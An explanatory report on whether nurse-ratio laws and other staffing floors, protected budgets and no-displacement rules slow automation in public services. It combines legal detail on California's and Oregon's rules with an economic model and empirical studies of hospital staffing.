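# Do staffing minimums and protected budgets slow automation in public services?

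## What are staffing floors, protected budgets and human-presence rules?

Many public services have rules that limit how far managers may cut staff or budgets. In California, for instance, a hospital must have at least one licensed nurse for every five patients on a general medical or surgical ward at all times, no matter how good its equipment is.

A smartwatch could let one nurse on a ward like that watch more patients. National University Hospital (2026), in Singapore, reported in July on a month-long trial in which patients recovering from surgery wore a smartwatch that tracked their blood pressure, pulse and blood oxygen. A nurse there needs about two minutes to take and record one patient's readings. The hospital expects that to fall to about 40 seconds once the watch sends its readings straight to the patient's electronic record. On the average ward at another Singapore hospital, Ng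 Teng Fong General, nurses spend 817 minutes a day on such checks, according to CHI's *Nurse Led Vital Signs Monitoring Reduction Protocol*. If each check there also took two-thirds less time, the ward would gain about nine hours of nursing time a day.

National University Hospital wants its nurses to spend the saved time on other care, and its announcement contains no plan to give them more patients. A manager short of money might instead assign more patients to each nurse. A ward of 30 patients needs six nurses at five patients each, but only five nurses at six patients each. In California, the ward would have to keep the sixth nurse no matter how much time the watch saved. Do rules like this one slow the replacement of workers by machines, and if so, by how much and with what drawbacks?

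The nurse with six patients is still hypothetical. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies and found that monitoring might save nurses time, but it also found too many alarms and a lot of double record-keeping. Researchers had mostly inferred the economic gains rather than measured them.

### Four kinds of rule

A staffing floor is the minimum number of workers a service may use. It can be a headcount, a crew size or a ratio. Under a ratio, the minimum rises and falls with the amount of service, as California's does with the number of patients.

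An inspector checks a staffing floor by counting people, and usually only certain people count. Under California's regulation, *R-37-01* (2003), a nurse manager counts only while giving direct care, and a hospital may not average its staffing across quiet and busy hours. Licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, may make up to half of the total on most wards. A hospital can therefore use some cheaper staff to meet the floor, but it cannot replace a required nurse with a machine.

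A ring-fenced budget is public money that its holder may spend only on a stated purpose, or whose total nobody may cut. Auditors check compliance by counting money. *Public health ring-fenced grant financial year 2026 to 2027* (2026) sets the terms on which local councils in England share £4.404 billion for public health in the current financial year. Two smaller ring-fences within the grant require councils to spend at least £152.8 million on helping smokers to quit and about £1.1 billion on drug and alcohol services. Councils can spend the money on wages and supplies, or on lasting assets such as equipment if they do not borrow to buy them. These conditions appear to allow a council to replace some of its stop-smoking advisers with an app.

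A human-presence rule requires a person to be there, or to take part, however much of the work a machine does. Nursing homes in the United States must have a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day, seven days a week, regardless of how much work that nurse does, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS scraps 24-hour RN rule for nursing facilities*. California's emergency departments have both a ratio and a presence rule. The ratio of one nurse to four patients would require only one nurse for three patients, but a separate sentence in the regulation requires two nurses to be physically in the department whenever any patient is there.

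A no-displacement rule forbids an employer to use a technology in ways that take away current employees' jobs, hours or duties. New York State has one for artificial intelligence in government. *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a leaflet from the public employees' union CSEA, lists the "transfer of existing duties" among the things the law forbids. Checking compliance therefore requires knowing who did a task before the software arrived. An agency could keep every employee on full pay and still break the law by giving one of their tasks to an AI system. Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a study hostile to the law, makes this point at length.

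Rules often combine these kinds. The US crew-size rule for trains is both a staffing floor and a human-presence rule, because it requires two crew members on board unless one would be at least as safe. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, considered the rule in August.

### Who makes the rules and who can undo them

A hospital considering a machine that will last ten years has reason to ask whether the staffing rule will last as long, which depends largely on who made the rule.

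These rules are hardest to remove when a legislature makes them, since that usually takes another statute or a court. *Staffing Legislation Landscape Report*, a survey by Matthews-Peacher and Brown for the American Nurses Association, describes how Oregon's legislature wrote nurse ratios for 12 hospital settings into law in 2023. The statute started the ratio on medical and surgical wards at one nurse to five patients and tightened it to one to four in June 2026, according to *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy*, an article by the nursing researcher Linda Aiken for the AFT, a union.

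California's legislature ordered nurse-to-patient ratios in 1999 and left the state health department to set the numbers. The ratios took effect in January 2004, after three years of rule-making and a long court fight (California Nurses Association, 2025). The department could revise the numbers through new rule-making, but it could not abolish the ratios without the legislature.

A staffing minimum is legally weaker when a regulator sets it on its own authority. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, set new staffing minimums for nursing homes, including a registered nurse on site around the clock. A federal judge in Texas struck down the round-the-clock requirement as beyond the agency's powers, and the agency did not appeal. Congress also barred the agency from enforcing parts of the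 rule until 30 September 2034, according to CMS. *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) removed the provisions in December 2025. The older rule, which requires a registered nurse for eight hours a day, is still in force.

Regulators cannot always drop a rule at will, though. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates train safety, proposed a two-person minimum for train crews and then tried to adopt the opposite policy. A court threw out the reversal because the agency had skipped the required public notice and had not fully explained its decision, as FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size* reported. The agency issued its present crew rule in 2024. Even after the Eleventh Circuit upheld that rule, the train drivers' union BLET called permanent protection the necessary next step, evidently because it does not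 regard a regulation as permanent.

Union contracts can go further than the law, but they bind only the employers that sign them, and only until the parties renegotiate. *California Nurse-to-Patient Ratios*, from the Californian health workers' union UNAC/UHCP, lists a ratio of one nurse to four patients on medical and surgical wards, compared with the state's one to five. Kaiser, a large hospital group, apparently agreed to the stricter ratio. In Oregon, such terms can outlast the contract because hospitals must copy staffing terms from earlier union contracts into their official staffing plans, unless a term directly conflicts with the law.

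Funders have the most freedom to change their rules. The minister responsible for England's public health grant sets its conditions for one financial year at a time, with the Treasury's consent, and can set different ones for the next. Rules made by legislatures can also be temporary. New York's no-displacement rule expires on 1 July 2028 unless lawmakers renew it.

### What the rules are meant to do

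The stated aim of these rules is seldom to slow automation. Matthews-Peacher and Brown give the usual argument for nurse ratios, that patients should receive adequate care and nurses should not be overloaded. The Federal Railroad Administration defended the second crew member as a safeguard who could catch errors and cope if the driver fell ill. The English grant funds public health work, and under its conditions councils must consider how to reduce inequalities among the people who use it.

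Jobs can matter a great deal in the politics of a rule even when its text deals only with safety. Reuters traced the crew-size rule both to public alarm over a 2023 derailment that spilled toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio, and to a union campaign to keep crews at their existing size. The clearest exceptions, which mention jobs explicitly, come from New York. The state's AI law names the displacement of employees as something to prevent, and in January 2026 a member of the New York State Assembly introduced a bill called the *automation displacement protection act* (2026).

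Researchers tend to test a rule against its stated purpose. Aiken's evidence on the nurse-ratio laws, for example, covers staffing levels, burnout, deaths and the cost of hospital stays. Aiken makes only a general remark about technology, that almost all of what hospitals have introduced so far has required more nursing rather than replacing it. Most claims about staffing rules and automation are therefore inferences from studies of other outcomes.

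### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A minister who says a staffing floor "protected jobs" could mean that the service employs more people than it did before the floor, or that it lost fewer jobs than it would have without one. The minister could also mean that the floor delayed labour-saving technology, which is equipment or software that provides the same service with fewer hours of human work.

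None of these implies the others. A hospital could hire nurses to meet a ratio and buy smartwatches in the same month, so staffing would rise without delaying the technology. A benefits office could shrink every year under a no-displacement rule and still have more clerks than it would have had without the rule. And a rule could delay a machine for years without saving any jobs, if managers would have used the machine to clear a backlog and kept everyone on.

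Attrition is the shrinking of a workforce when people who leave or retire are not replaced. It makes job losses harder to measure because a count of layoffs misses them. An office of 100 clerks that loses five a year and hires nobody has 75 after five years without dismissing anyone. A rule that protected only current staff would allow this, whereas a floor of 100 clerks would require the office to fill each vacancy.

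### Comparing with places that have no such rule

Payroll records can show whether a service has more staff than before, but not how many jobs it would have lost without the rule or when it would have introduced the machine. Nobody can observe the same service with and without the rule at the same time, so researchers usually estimate what would have happened by looking at a similar place that never had the rule.

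Difference-in-differences is the commonest way of making that comparison. The researcher measures the change over time in the places with the rule, measures the change over the same period in the places without it, and subtracts one from the other. Take two invented regions whose benefits offices both begin to use new software:

| | Clerks before | Clerks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with a staffing rule | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
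| Region without one | 1,000 | 800 | −200 |

The estimated effect of the rule is −100 − (−200), or 100 jobs kept. Someone who looked only at the region with the rule would see a loss of 100 jobs and might call the rule a failure.

The subtraction gives the right answer only if the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. They can check whether the regions moved together in earlier years, but they can't confirm that they would have continued to do so without the rule. The assumption is especially shaky for staffing rules. Places with strong unions are more likely to pass such rules and might well have automated more slowly anyway, in which case researchers would attribute the unions' effect to the rule. Employers may also begin hiring while a rule is still in the courts, so the "before" data would already include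 part of its effect.

Researchers can also miss a staffing law's effect by studying the wrong hospitals. Massachusetts passed a law in 2014 that requires one nurse for every one or two patients in intensive care. Researchers compared six of the state's academic medical centres with 114 elsewhere, found no difference in how staffing changed, and concluded that the law had failed. Aiken, an advocate of ratios, replies that staffing already varies little among intensive care units, especially those in big teaching hospitals. The study left out smaller community hospitals, where the law was more likely to make a difference.

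A staffing floor can change staffing only where it is binding, meaning it makes an employer keep more staff than it would otherwise choose. Before New York State required one nurse for every two intensive-care patients, its hospitals ranged from 1.8 to 4.3 patients per nurse. The hospital at 1.8 already met the new rule, while the one at 4.3 would have to more than double its nurses or take fewer patients.

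The same subtraction can be used to study the arrival of a technology, by comparing the share of wards that use a device instead of the number of clerks. This only works if some hospitals already use the device, and wearable monitors are barely at that stage. In a review covering 19 countries, Shaw and colleagues describe the use of these monitors on acute hospital wards as still limited. So the absence of smartwatches from a Californian ward in 2026 is not evidence that the nurse ratio kept them out.

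## How can a staffing rule change the choice between workers and machines?

Suppose a monitoring system did let one nurse look after more patients on the 30-patient ward, which needs six nurses under a one-to-five rule. In this invented example, each post costs $600,000 a year because covering it around the clock takes several nurses. A system costing $500,000 a year would let four posts provide the same care.

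Without the rule, the hospital would cut two posts and save $1.2 million in wages, or $700,000 after paying for the system. With the rule, it has to keep all six posts, so buying the system would leave it $500,000 worse off. The purchase would make sense only if the system improved care or reduced the need for staff the rule does not cover.

A slightly looser rule changes the decision:

| Rule | Posts without the system | Posts with the system | Wages saved | Net gain from buying it |
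|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | $1,200,000 | $700,000 |
| One nurse to six patients | 6 | 5 | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| One nurse to five patients | 6 | 6 | $0 | −$500,000 |

Under a rule of one nurse to six patients, the hospital still buys the system but cuts one post instead of two. The stricter rule saves both posts and stops the purchase.

The hospital can also cut the sixth post without a machine by closing five beds. That leaves 25 patients, for whom the one-to-five rule requires only five nurses. The hospital saves $600,000 in wages but loses the income from those beds.

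### The general model

Economists describe this choice as a problem of minimising cost. The provider picks a number of workers, L, and an amount of equipment, K, to make its total cost as small as possible:

wL + rK

Each year, a worker costs w and a unit of equipment costs r. The provider's workers and equipment must together be able to produce Q, the amount of service, which on the ward is the number of patients. The provider must also obey the staffing floor, L ≥ ρQ, where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the number of workers the rule requires for each unit of service. On the ward, ρ is one-fifth.

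Where the floor binds, relaxing it by one worker would save the provider money. Call that saving μ (mu).

A provider with no floor adjusts its mix until the last dollar spent on workers yields as much service as the last dollar spent on equipment. Under a binding floor, each worker does two things for the provider: the worker produces service and also helps to satisfy the rule, which is worth μ. The provider therefore chooses the mix it would have chosen if a worker cost only w − μ. In symbols,

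MPL / MPK = (w − μ) / r

where MPL is the extra service from one more worker and MPK is the extra service from one more unit of equipment. Pay does not fall, but workers become cheaper relative to machines in the provider's calculation.

The floor also makes the service more expensive. Each extra unit of service requires the provider to employ ρ more workers, which adds μρ to the unit's cost. On the ward, six posts for 30 patients cost $120,000 a bed, while four posts and the monitoring system would cost about $97,000.

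The formula works best when a provider can buy equipment in small amounts, but a ward must buy a whole monitoring system or none. Lowering the ward's staffing minimum from six posts to five would save only $100,000, because the hospital would have to buy the system to do without the sixth nurse. Lowering it again to four would save another $600,000, because the hospital would already have the system.

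Under a fixed headcount, the number of staff required stays the same as output grows, whereas under a ratio it rises. If a train needs two crew members whatever its length, the rule adds nothing to the cost of an extra wagon. The rule therefore gives the railway a reason to carry more freight with each crew.

### Why a minimum wage works the other way

Staffing floors and minimum wages both protect workers by law, but they have opposite effects on the choice between workers and machines. Raja (2023), in *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, a study of California's nurse ratios, calls the ratios a "labor quantity floor" and minimum wages "labor price floors". A minimum wage makes machines more attractive by raising w, while a binding staffing floor makes machines less attractive by lowering the effective cost of a worker to w − μ.

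The evidence on minimum wages fits this account. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders and found that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by roughly 8 per cent relative to the average. If 50 plants in 1,000 would otherwise have adopted robots, about 54 would do so after the rise. Fortune (2026) reported similar findings from Turkey, China and Germany.

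Factories sell their output for profit, though, and a public service may try less hard to keep costs down. A manager who must return every saving to the treasury has little reason to buy the monitoring system, even without a staffing rule.

Hospitals seem to respond to the relative cost of workers and equipment. Acemoglu and Finkelstein (2008), in *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries*, studied a change in how Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, paid hospitals. Until October 1983, Medicare reimbursed them for labour and capital costs. It then began paying a fixed sum per admission, from which hospitals had to cover labour, but continued to reimburse capital separately. This made labour more expensive relative to capital, especially for hospitals with many Medicare patients.

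Those hospitals cut labour while their spending on capital hardly changed. On average, the reform raised the ratio of capital to labour by about 4 per cent a year over its first three years. The researchers also tracked a list of facilities, such as scanners and surgical units. The average hospital had about 25 of them, and the reform led it to add roughly one more. A staffing floor should push hospitals the opposite way, but this is an inference, since Acemoglu and Finkelstein did not study one. They also warn that their result is not direct evidence that higher wages spur technology, because the reform changed hospitals' revenue per patient as well as the cost of labour.

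### What the model predicts

A staffing minimum should have no effect where employers already exceed it. California's intensive care units offer a test of this, because the state had required one nurse for every two patients there since the 1970s and most hospitals already exceeded the minimum when the newer law came in. Raja found that the law had no significant effect on most outcomes in those units.

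Whether a floor binds also depends on the quality and price of the available machines. If the monitoring system cost $1.3 million a year, the invented ward would keep six nurses with or without the rule. If the price fell below $1.2 million, the same rule would bind. A study done while the machines were poor or expensive therefore can't show that a floor will remain harmless.

Where a staffing floor binds, providers should buy less labour-saving technology but continue to buy technology that helps the staff they have to employ. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2010) calls a technology strongly labour-saving if it reduces what an additional worker contributes, and strongly labour-complementary if it increases that contribution. He shows that scarce labour encourages the first kind and discourages the second. A floor makes a provider employ more labour than it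 would choose, which by the same logic should reverse both effects. A hospital that must employ six nurses might reject a system that makes two of them unnecessary and buy one that helps all six notice a deteriorating patient sooner. A researcher who counted all new equipment together could miss this change.

A staffing minimum is likely to reduce the number of jobs it doesn't cover. Nurses required by the rule can carry meal trays at no extra wage cost, and a manager on a fixed budget may have to cut other spending to pay them. Bowblis and Hyer (2013), in *Nursing Home Staffing Requirements and Input Substitution*, studied American nursing homes from 1999 to 2004 and found that homes employed fewer people in housekeeping, food service and resident activities when states raised their minimums for nursing staff. Counting only nurses would therefore overstate how many jobs such a rule protects.

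Services should also become smaller, since each unit costs more, and some users should move to providers the rule does not cover. *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* (Hotz and Xiao, 2005) reports evidence of both in American child care. It uses census data from 1987, 1992 and 1997 to follow individual centres and local markets as states changed their rules. Stricter rules reduced the number of child care centres, especially in poorer areas, and the surviving centres did not hire more workers to compensate. Stricter staff-to-child ratios raised the revenues of family day care homes, where one person looks after children at home under lighter regulation. Hotz and Xiao infer that some children had moved there. The share of centres good enough for accreditation also rose, so families who kept a place may have gained. Raja found that California's staffing ratios led hospitals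 to close beds.

The last prediction is that employers will have more reason to lobby against a fixed staffing rule as machines improve, because the rule will cost them more. If a later monitoring system cost only $200,000 and allowed the ward to run with three posts, the hospital would forgo $1.6 million a year by keeping the ratio, instead of $700,000. *Resistance to Technology Adoption* (Desmet and Parente, 2014) models a similar contest over craft guilds, associations of skilled workers who could block a new technique. In small markets the technique was unprofitable, so workers had no reason to organise. In medium-sized markets they organised and blocked it, and in large markets the profits were great enough to overcome their resistance. If staffing floors follow the same pattern, they will delay a moderately useful machine for longer than a very useful one.

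### How a floor could speed up automation

A staffing minimum raises the cost of the service it covers, which gives providers a reason to look for alternatives that need no covered staff. Suppose a hospital could care for some of the ward's patients at home, using remote monitoring, for $110,000 per place a year, and the staffing ratio did not apply there. Without the ratio, the hospital would choose the ward, which would cost $97,000 a bed with the new system. With the ratio, the ward would cost $120,000 a bed, so home care would be cheaper. The ratio would therefore prevent a modest use of machines on the ward while encouraging a more radical use of them in patients' homes.

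Hospitals can also meet a staffing ratio with fewer nurses by using treatments that send patients home sooner, because a rule of one nurse to five patients counts only the patients who are in hospital. After the Medicare reform, stays became shorter as hospitals adopted more technology. Acemoglu and Finkelstein suggest that hospitals were using intensive treatment early in a stay to replace later days of nursing. A nurse ratio would still let hospitals save on nursing this way, even though it removes the saving from a machine that only lets each nurse watch more patients.

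It is hard to predict how often a staffing floor leads to automation of this kind. A provider needs a workable alternative, and that alternative does not have to involve machines. The family day care homes in Hotz and Xiao's study had no employees, and their owners did all the work themselves. The floor there appears to have moved care from one group of workers to another.

### Featherbedding and efficient bargains

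If the ward installed the system, it would have six nurses where four could provide the same care. A critic might call the other two posts featherbedding, meaning paid posts with little or no useful work. Gomberg (1961), in *Featherbedding*, notes that this was management's term and that the arguments over it had been framed in terms of health and safety. Time's *Featherbedding* explained that US law forbade payment for services "which are not performed", but that the Supreme Court allowed such posts if the worker performed any service at all. That test does little to distinguish featherbedding from useful work. Whether the ward's two extra posts are featherbedding depends on what the nurses do; if they catch complications the system misses, the hospital is paying for better care.

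Some historical cases are clearer. Bridgman's *Competition, work rules and productivity* (2015) describes Australian breweries that still employed men to clean up after horses in the late 1970s, decades after the horses had gone. When Pacific ports began pouring grain into ships instead of loading it in bags, work rules required a gang of dockworkers to stand and watch.

It is puzzling that a union would want this, since a more productive employer could pay higher wages. Bridgman's answer starts from a monopoly employer whose union wants to keep all its members in work and then to raise their pay. The employer's output is

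y = An − κ

where n is the number of hours it pays for, A is the output of a productive hour, and κ (kappa) is output lost because some paid hours produce nothing. If the union demands only higher wages, the employer cuts jobs. If it also demands idle posts, it can take more of the monopoly's profit without losing members.

In this model, a better machine raises A, so the employer needs fewer hours for production and for the idle posts. If customers would buy only a little more at a lower price, employment falls and the union resists the machine. The union will accept the machine if it can add enough idle posts to keep everyone employed, as the Pacific dockworkers did with grain. Bridgman concludes that a law against new work rules could slow the adoption of technology. A staffing floor might likewise lead workers to accept a machine they would otherwise block, although the employer would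 then save little or nothing on wages.

Other economists argue that a staffing rule can be an efficient bargain, meaning neither side could do better without making the other worse off. In Johnson's 1990 model, as Bridgman summarises it, a union that cares about jobs as well as pay accepts lower wages in return for more employment, and the additional workers all produce something.

A contract in which a union accepts lower pay to protect jobs usually has to fix the number of workers. *Unionization and Cost of Production*, a 1987 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, explains that pay under such contracts is normally higher than what the last worker brings in. Suppose a worker is paid $60 an hour, brings in $50 and could earn $40 elsewhere. Cutting the job would save the employer $10 an hour but cost the worker $20, so the two sides together are better off if the job continues.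 The union can offer lower pay for its other members in exchange for keeping the job, and the staffing rule stops the employer from paying less and cutting the job anyway.

*Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) treats even overstaffing as the outcome of an efficient bargain between a mining company and its union. The bargain is efficient only for those two parties. Taxpayers and patients usually take no part when a hospital and a union negotiate, and they may pay for posts that suit both sides. They may also gain from a staffing minimum that neither side would have chosen, if it improves care.

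Competition can break up such arrangements. After cheap Brazilian ore reached the United States in the 1980s, Minnesota's iron mines cut their job categories from nearly 30 to fewer than 10, and labour productivity in American iron mining almost doubled. The gain came after unions conceded changes in working practices, and Bridgman stresses that new technology does not explain it. A VoxEU column cites the case to argue that governments should use trade to weaken groups that block innovation. Few public hospitals or benefits offices face such competition, so pressure on their staffing rules has to come mainly from budgets and politics.

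An employer can also pay a union to give up a staffing rule. In 1960 the union for dockworkers on the American west coast gave up its restrictive rules in return for payments and benefits, including a guarantee of 35 hours' wages a week for registered workers who met minimum work requirements. Bridgman finds such deals rare and thinks they are hardest to reach where the gain in productivity would be largest. The rules waste the most labour where customers hardly respond to price, but an employer with such customers also gains few extra sales from becoming more efficient, so it has little extra profit to share with the union. The model describes a profit-making monopoly, which a public service resembles only in part. A hospital that paid to end its ratio could keep the $700,000 a year from the monitoring system without treating more patients. But if a legislature had set the ratio, the hospital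 and the union could not remove it by agreement.

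## What did nurse-ratio laws do to hospital jobs and technology?

California has the longest record of hospital nurse ratios ordered by a legislature, and economists and nursing researchers have studied it closely. They measured nurse staffing, wages, beds and patients' health far more often than equipment, so there is less evidence on automation, and much of it is indirect.

The governor signed the law, Assembly Bill 394, in October 1999. Hospitals saw draft ratios in January 2002 and final ones in July 2003, and had to comply from January 2004. Raja found that understaffed hospitals did not start to catch up with the others until the final ratios came out, so the years before 2003 are a fairly clean baseline.

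The ratio on medical and surgical wards began at one nurse to six patients and was due to tighten to one to five a year later. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration suspended the stricter ratio in November 2004, but a court overturned this in March 2005, according to California HealthCare Foundation's *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios* (2009). Hospitals had to comply from that April.

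### Who counts towards the ratio

The ratio depends on the type of unit:

| Hospital unit | Most patients per nurse | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 2 | Critically ill |
| Step-down | 3 | Less ill, but may need equipment such as a ventilator |
| Telemetry | 4 | Stable, on continuous heart monitoring |
| Medical and surgical | 5 | Need less care than step-down patients |
| Psychiatric | 6 | Need psychiatric care |

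Units with more equipment generally have stricter ratios because their patients are sicker. A patient who moves from a surgical ward to a telemetry unit, for example, gets both a heart monitor and a larger share of a nurse's time. A hospital therefore can't cite its heart monitors as a reason to have fewer nurses. Giving surgical patients smartwatches that track blood pressure, pulse and oxygen would probably not reclassify their ward as a telemetry unit, because the regulation defines telemetry by the need to monitor the heart's electrical signals.

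Monitoring software cannot count towards the ratio, but the position is less clear for virtual nurses, who work by video from another room or city and might take a patient's history or explain how to use medicines at home. The regulation lets a nurse help with specific, time-limited tasks for a patient assigned to a colleague, so a virtual nurse could do this work. But the colleague would still be responsible for the patient, and the ward would need as many nurses as before.

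A hospital might try to go further and make the remote nurse responsible for patients. There is some room to argue that this is allowed, because the general ratio does not mention presence, whereas other rules require two nurses to be physically present in emergency departments and a registered nurse to be present in every unit on each shift. But nurses must also give "direct patient care", which suggests someone at the bedside, so a hospital that relied on the looser reading would be taking a legal risk.

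The ratio does not protect work that needs no nursing licence, such as moving supplies, so hospitals may automate that work freely. It also does not protect nurses above the minimum. However, according to the California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022), hospitals must also score how much nursing each patient needs and add staff where the scores require it, and inspectors check both the ratio and the scoring system. A hospital with a good monitoring system could presumably argue that its patients needed fewer of these additional nurses. But each hospital designs its own scoring system, and Raja cites evidence that an earlier version of this requirement did little to constrain staffing.

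### What changed on the wards

The law affected some hospitals much more than others, so Raja's study compares the two groups. It divides 212 hospitals by their average staffing on medical and surgical wards from 2000 to 2002. Those with fewer than one nurse for every four patients form the affected group, and the rest form the comparison group. The cut-off is stricter than the legal ratio because a hospital that complied on average over a year could still have fallen short on many shifts. The main results cover 1996 to 2010.

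In the affected hospitals, the ratios added 58 minutes of nursing per patient per day, an increase of 21 per cent, after adjusting for changes in how ill the patients were. Without that adjustment, the increase was 36 minutes. Registered nurses supplied about two-thirds of the extra time, and licensed vocational nurses supplied the rest. The hospitals with the fewest nurses at the start added the most.

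The average hourly pay of registered nurses in the affected hospitals fell by 3.3 per cent relative to the comparison group. Raja attributes this to the hospitals hiring younger and more recently licensed nurses, who earn less. The hospital accounts do not include individual nurses' pay, so this explanation rests on surveys, union contracts and licensing records.

Even with cheaper recruits, the wage bill per patient day rose 9 per cent. Affected hospitals, which averaged 118 beds, also closed about 16 of them, or 14 per cent. Raja argues that hospitals closed beds because each staffed bed now cost more, not because they couldn't find nurses. A shortage of recruits should have eased over time and let the beds reopen, but bed numbers stayed down. Patients may have lost little, because only 56 per cent of the beds had been in use before the law.

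Hospitals do not seem to have paid for the nurses by cutting many other workers. Total staff time per patient, excluding doctors, rose by 52 minutes a day, only six minutes less than the rise in nursing time alone. *Staffing Changes Before and After Mandated Nurse-to-Patient Ratios in California's Hospitals* also reports no evident fall in support staff. But when the California HealthCare Foundation interviewed managers at 12 hospitals, it found that several of the hospitals had reduced support staff, leaving registered nurses to do tasks such as bathing patients. These cuts were evidently too small or too scattered to show clearly in the averages.

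Raja attributes the limited substitution partly to California's scope-of-practice rules, which specify the tasks each type of health worker may perform. Even without the ratio, a hospital could not give a nurse's medication round to an aide. The same rules may limit which tasks a hospital can give to software. If so, repealing the ratio would remove only one barrier to automation.

### More nurses per patient, or more nurses?

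Researchers using other methods also found that nursing time per patient increased. A team from the University of Pennsylvania and Arizona State University, led by Matthew McHugh, studied hospital staffing from 1997 to 2008, according to California Healthline's *California Hospitals Added RNs in Response to Nurse Staffing Law*. The team found half an hour more nursing per patient day than it would have expected without the law, according to Becker's ASC. This is less than Raja's 58 minutes, probably because Raja measured the effect only in hospitals that started with low staffing.

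Hospital filings from 1998 to 2007 show that the law reduced the average nurse's load by almost one patient. Staffing improved slightly less at safety-net hospitals, which treat many people who cannot pay, than at other hospitals. Despite some people's fears, safety-net hospitals did not reduce the proportion of registered nurses among their nursing staff.

*The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (Munnich, 2014) seems to conflict with all this. Nurse-to-patient ratios on medical and surgical wards rose substantially, but two national surveys showed no effect on the total number of registered nurses in California's hospitals or on the hours they worked.

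Both findings can be true because a ratio can rise without hiring. Suppose a hospital has 20 nurses on duty for 120 patients, or one to six. If it closes 20 beds, the same 20 nurses care for 100 patients, or one to five. A hospital can also reclassify a nurse manager as a ward nurse, which adds one nurse to the ward but none to the state's total. Munnich suggests that hospital closures and reclassification offset the new hiring. Raja's method cannot settle the question because it measures the gap between two groups of Californian hospitals, not the statewide total.

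Other researchers disagree with Munnich about the total. Harless (2019), in *Reassessing the labor market effects of California's minimum nurse staffing regulations*, used the largest national survey of registered nurses and found that their employment grew significantly faster in California than in other states after the ratios took effect. Their wages also grew relative to those in four other occupations. *Legislating Labor Demand in the Hospital Sector*, which uses 1992–2008 data from every state, likewise reports that higher wages drew nurses to California.

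Based on this later work, the law more likely than not increased the number of nurses, but the size of the increase is uncertain. California was also expanding its nursing schools to relieve a shortage. It gained 26 programmes between 2000 and 2007, an increase of a quarter, which would have raised employment even without the ratios.

### A test in the 2008 recession

A recession shows whether a staffing ratio holds when managers badly want to save money. *The impact of California's staffing mandate and the economic recession* (Dierkes, Do and colleagues, 2022) tracked registered nurses' hours per patient day in California and other states over 20 years. Staffing changed at a similar rate in California and the other states before the ratios, then grew faster in California afterwards. During the recession that began in 2008, staffing held steady in California but fell in the other states.

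This is probably the best evidence that the ratios stopped hospitals from cutting nurses. In the California HealthCare Foundation's interviews, several nursing managers also said the staffing law made it easier to win funds or avoid cuts. Chief executives said they had to find the money elsewhere in their budgets, in some cases by reducing services.

A machine that saves nursing time would also give managers a reason to cut staff, so the ratios might protect nurses from automation as they did from the recession. But this is an inference. Unlike a recession, which a hospital can wait out, a cheap and reliable machine would make the ratio costly every year. Dierkes and colleagues also measured hours per patient, so their result does not show that hospitals kept every job.

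### What is known about technology

The economic model predicts that hospitals bound by a ratio will buy less labour-saving equipment. Raja tested this only indirectly, by measuring what hospitals spent on leasing buildings and equipment per patient day. Raja estimated that the ratios increased this spending, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

That result does not rule out an effect of the ratios on automation. Lease costs combine rent on buildings with rent on equipment such as scanners, and presumably exclude equipment that a hospital bought outright. They also do not separate machines that replace nurses from machines that help them.

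The closest study of a particular technology is by Furukawa, Raghu and Shao (2010). They followed 326 Californian hospitals from 1998 to 2007 and compared each hospital's medical and surgical units before and after it introduced electronic medical records. The second stage of implementation was associated with 15 to 26 per cent more registered nurse hours per patient day, although they had expected the records to reduce demand for nurses. Costs per discharge were 6 to 10 per cent higher with electronic records, and the third stage was associated with 3 to 4 per cent lower death rates for some conditions.

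In Arizona State University's *Electronic medical records involve some negatives*, Raghu suggested that the software reduced some paperwork but may have added a lot of time at computers, especially while staff were learning to use it. Raghu also said most hospitals had fitted the software into their existing routines instead of rethinking the work. On this account, the technology did not save labour in those years, so nurses needed no ratio to protect them from it.

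The ratios make the result harder to interpret because they took effect in the middle of the study. If understaffed hospitals were hiring nurses to meet the law while they installed new software, some of the increase may have come from the law. The ratios could also have hidden labor savings, since a hospital already at the minimum could not have cut nurses even if the software had halved their paperwork. An absence of cuts in California is therefore weak evidence of what hospitals would have done with the same software elsewhere.

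There appears to be no published study comparing the adoption of labour-saving technology in states with and without nurse ratios. Researchers could start by combining the data used by Furukawa and colleagues with the data used by Raja. Furukawa and colleagues knew when each hospital introduced electronic records, and they took their staffing figures from the same series of state financial reports that Raja used. The combined data would show whether hospitals that had to hire nurses to meet the ratio adopted electronic records earlier or later than hospitals that already complied.

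Even that would be a weak test, because electronic records did not save nursing time. Wearable monitors would be a better subject if they turn out to save time. Oregon might then be more useful to study than California, because its ratio for medical and surgical wards tightened only in June 2026, just as hospitals are trying out these monitors. Researchers could compare Oregon's hospitals with similar ones in states without ratios, but they would need to record which devices each hospital bought and how it used the time saved.

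### Psychiatric hospitals get ratios in 2026

The 1999 law also covered separate psychiatric hospitals, but the state took more than two decades to write ratios for them. It acted after the San Francisco Chronicle alleged chronic understaffing, assaults and preventable deaths. The health department says it has cited psychiatric hospitals over at least 17 patient deaths, according to Working Nurse's *Nursing & Healthcare News*.

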